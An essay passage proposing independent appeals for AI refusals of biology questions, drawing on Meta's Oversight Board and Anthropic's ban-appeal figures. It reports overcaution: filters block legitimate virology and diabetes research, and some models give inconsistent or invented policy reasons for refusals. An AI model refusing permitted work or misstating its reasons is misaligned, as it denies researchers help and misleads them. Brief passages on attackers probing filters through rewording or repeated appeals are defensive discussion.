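Critics also complain about how little the Board may decide. It could not rule on disabled accounts until this year. In its first such case, on 4 June 2026, it upheld the ban but called for clearer rules, due process and better appeals, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. Meta changed its fact-checking and moderation policies in 2025 without involving the Board. A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and organisations then urged the Board's members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*.

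The Oversight Board's other weakness is that it depends on Meta for money. Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take funds back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can stop adding more. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Carozza announced that the Board's work was secure through 2028. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the budget significantly this year, planned further cuts and might pay nothing after 2028. The Board would like to work for AI companies too, but Meta had not moved forward with the idea, according to Quartz (2026).

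### What a refused user can do today

When an AI system refuses a request, the user usually gets a short notice and, in Anthropic's apps, an answer from a weaker model. The user can press a thumbs-down button and type a comment, which may help the company improve its filter. They can also reword the question, try another company or apply for a verification programme. No leading developer offers an appeal that ends in a decision on the refused question.

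The notice rarely helps the user understand what went wrong. When OpenAI blocked a question about acidity in infected cells, the virologist in Taiwan who had asked it reasonably concluded that the filter had reacted to the words "virus" and "replication", but had no way to check. In the same discussion, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher described extra checks on every message and occasional blocks on harmless ones, also without learning why.

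Asking a model why it refused a request may mislead the user. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested ten models with requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive ones. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that a model's account of its own refusal is unreliable, and asks companies to tell users whether a law, a company policy or government pressure led to a refusal. The study used only a few prompts and concerned politics, but the warning applies equally to a model that invents a biosafety rule.

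Users can formally appeal the closure of their accounts. Anthropic publishes totals every six months, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier rows below come from the January edition, the August 2025 edition and *Platform Security* (2025), the page's original title.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
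| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about twenty-fivefold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. Many of the banned accounts probably belonged to spammers and resellers who never appeal. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by rule or country, so we can't tell from them how many biologists were wrongly banned. None of the figures include refusals.

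European law does not obviously fill the gap. Anthropic reports under the Digital Services Act only for certain features of its Claude app. Legislators wrote the Act mainly with posts, listings and search results in mind, and a model's refusal to answer is none of these. European users have a better claim to a statement of reasons when Anthropic closes their account than when it blocks their question.

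### Reasons without a map of the filter

Developers have a good argument against copying the platforms' notices. If a notice identifies "transmissibility" as the word that triggered a block, attackers as well as ordinary users will leave it out next time.

A visible block already gives an attacker some information, since he can try a hundred wordings and note which ones get through. Telling users which general rule applied, and whether the model or a filter stopped the request, would help him only slightly more. It would help an honest user a good deal, because she would know whether to remove an attachment, seek verification or complain. The company can keep the classifier's score and the exact wording of its internal rule secret from all users, as long as an independent reviewer sees both under a duty of confidentiality. European experience suggests that companies will often fail to supply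 this material unless the reviewer has a firm right to it.

An attacker could also use appeals to find the boundary, by submitting one borderline request after another. Appellants would therefore have to identify themselves, and the panel would have to limit how often each could appeal. These rules would deter some honest scientists too, particularly those who have reason to fear their own governments.

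### Errors that nobody else sees

Other people may notice when a post is deleted, because it was usually public, but only the user sees a refused question. She will normally reword it within a minute instead of waiting 65 days for a ruling. Individual appeals would therefore catch only a small share of mistakes.

Appeals by category of research would cover more refusals. A university or scientific society could challenge how a filter treats the selection of vaccine fragments, for example, using a dozen real refusals as evidence. A ruling on one category could guide later cases. Campaign groups already bring disputes to Appeals Centre Europe in batches. An article excerpted by The Living Library proposes that frontier laboratories set up an internal court whose decisions on ambiguous rules would build up a kind of common law. Building up precedents is attractive, but with an internal court,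 researchers would be appealing to the company that refused them.

A developer could commission audits to find wrongful blocks that nobody appeals. Independent biologists would read a random sample of requests, with names and countries removed, and decide which ones the filter should have allowed. To compare countries, auditors would have to measure the share of legitimate requests blocked, which requires sampling allowed requests as well as blocked ones. Suppose that scientists in each of two countries send a total of 1,000 legitimate biology requests, and the filter blocks 100 from the first country and 300 from the second, where more laboratories study dangerous endemic diseases. The filter has blocked 10 per cent of legitimate requests from the first country and 30 per cent from the second. If it also catches one harmful request from each, more than 99 per cent of its blocks are wrong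 in both countries, so measuring only the share of blocks that are wrong would miss the difference.

With 400 legitimate requests from a country, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. Small countries might not have that many, and if a country had only three virologists, publishing its figures could expose what they work on. Auditors could combine such countries into regions.

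The reviewers should include scientists from places where the diseases are common, since they know which methods are routine there. The Oversight Board's figures suggest that appointing these scientists won't be enough to bring in appeals from those places, so the panel would also need to accept cases in several languages and advertise through local universities.

### When a reversal cannot be undone

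The best reason not to simply copy the social media model is that nobody can take back a working method for making a virus more dangerous, whereas Meta can delete a post again if the Oversight Board wrongly restores it. This difference should change the procedure in several ways.

Users could not appeal refusals of requests for help with mass killing. For other requests, the developer would release an answer only if two reviewers agreed to it. If each reviewer independently approved 10 per cent of dangerous requests, both would approve 1 per cent. But if each also wrongly rejected 10 per cent of legitimate requests, they would disagree on 18 per cent of those, so a third reviewer should settle disagreements. This would raise the share of dangerous requests approved to nearly 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single reviewer.

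A panel reviewing AI refusals would have to give up default rulings. Ruling for a user because Facebook failed to send a photograph does little harm, but a panel shouldn't release virology advice because a company missed a deadline. The company should pay a penalty instead, and the panel should publish how often the company misses deadlines.

A successful appeal could also lift the block for only one user and one project at first. The developer would test the filter against disguised requests before unblocking the whole category for everybody.

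Existing practice is easier to adapt for protecting the panel's own independence. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends irrevocable funding, fixed terms, global membership, published reasons and a clear line between binding decisions and advice. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board and so have an interest in its model, but Meta's cuts suggest that their list is, if anything, too short. Several developers could pay into one fund, so that no single company could close the panel by withdrawing its support.

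### A refused vaccine question, from block to ruling

No developer offers the following procedure, though most of its parts exist somewhere. Suppose a virologist in Lagos is designing a Lassa vaccine. On Monday she uploads the sequences of 40 strains and asks Fable which fragments of the virus's surface protein vary least and are likely to provoke an immune response. A classifier blocks the request, and a weaker model answers instead.

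According to the notice, a filter stopped her request under the rule on viruses and immunity, no government asked for the block, and the block does not count against her account. The notice includes a case number and a link for appeals. She agrees to let reviewers read the conversation and the files. As evidence, she adds her university staff page, her laboratory's biosafety approval, the Nigerian government's call for vaccine research and two published papers that used the same method on other viruses.

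The company has two working days to reply, the same time Anthropic aims for in the lowest tier of its cybersecurity programme. On Wednesday, one of the company's biologists, who did not help write the filter's rules, rejects the appeal. He explains that a list of fragments the immune system recognises might also suggest which ones to alter so that the immune system no longer recognises them.

She takes the case to the outside panel that afternoon. The company has five days to send the classifier's score, the internal rule and the reasons its biologist gave. The panel assigns a Lassa specialist from another West African country and a biosecurity expert, neither of whom works for a developer. Because her vaccine is unpublished, she may object to a reviewer who is a direct competitor.

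The reviewers have a week to check whether published papers already describe the method, whether an open-weight model could do the task equally well, and how much the answer would help somebody trying to make the virus more dangerous. They agree that vaccine designers routinely publish rankings of stable fragments. Predicting which mutations would escape immunity is riskier, and she didn't ask for it. They overturn the block on the ranking and keep the filter for escape mutations.

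The ruling binds the company, which must let Fable answer her within two days and may keep logs of the project. If she later asks about escape mutations, the filter will still block her questions. She gets her answer in just over two weeks.

The panel also recommends unblocking this kind of ranking for everyone. The company has 60 days to respond publicly, as Meta does, and uses that time to test whether attackers could disguise a request for escape mutations as vaccine design. If they could do so easily, the company may keep the general block but must allow these rankings for anyone who supplies evidence like hers. The panel publishes a summary that omits her name, her sequences and the classifier's score.

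Two weeks would still be too slow during an outbreak or before a grant deadline, and the Oversight Board's expedited track allows 30 days. The panel would need reviewers on call and a limit of perhaps three days for urgent cases. If 1,000 researchers appealed each month and every case took two reviewers two hours each, the work would occupy about 27 full-time scientists. The frontier developers could pay for that, though a small charity could not.
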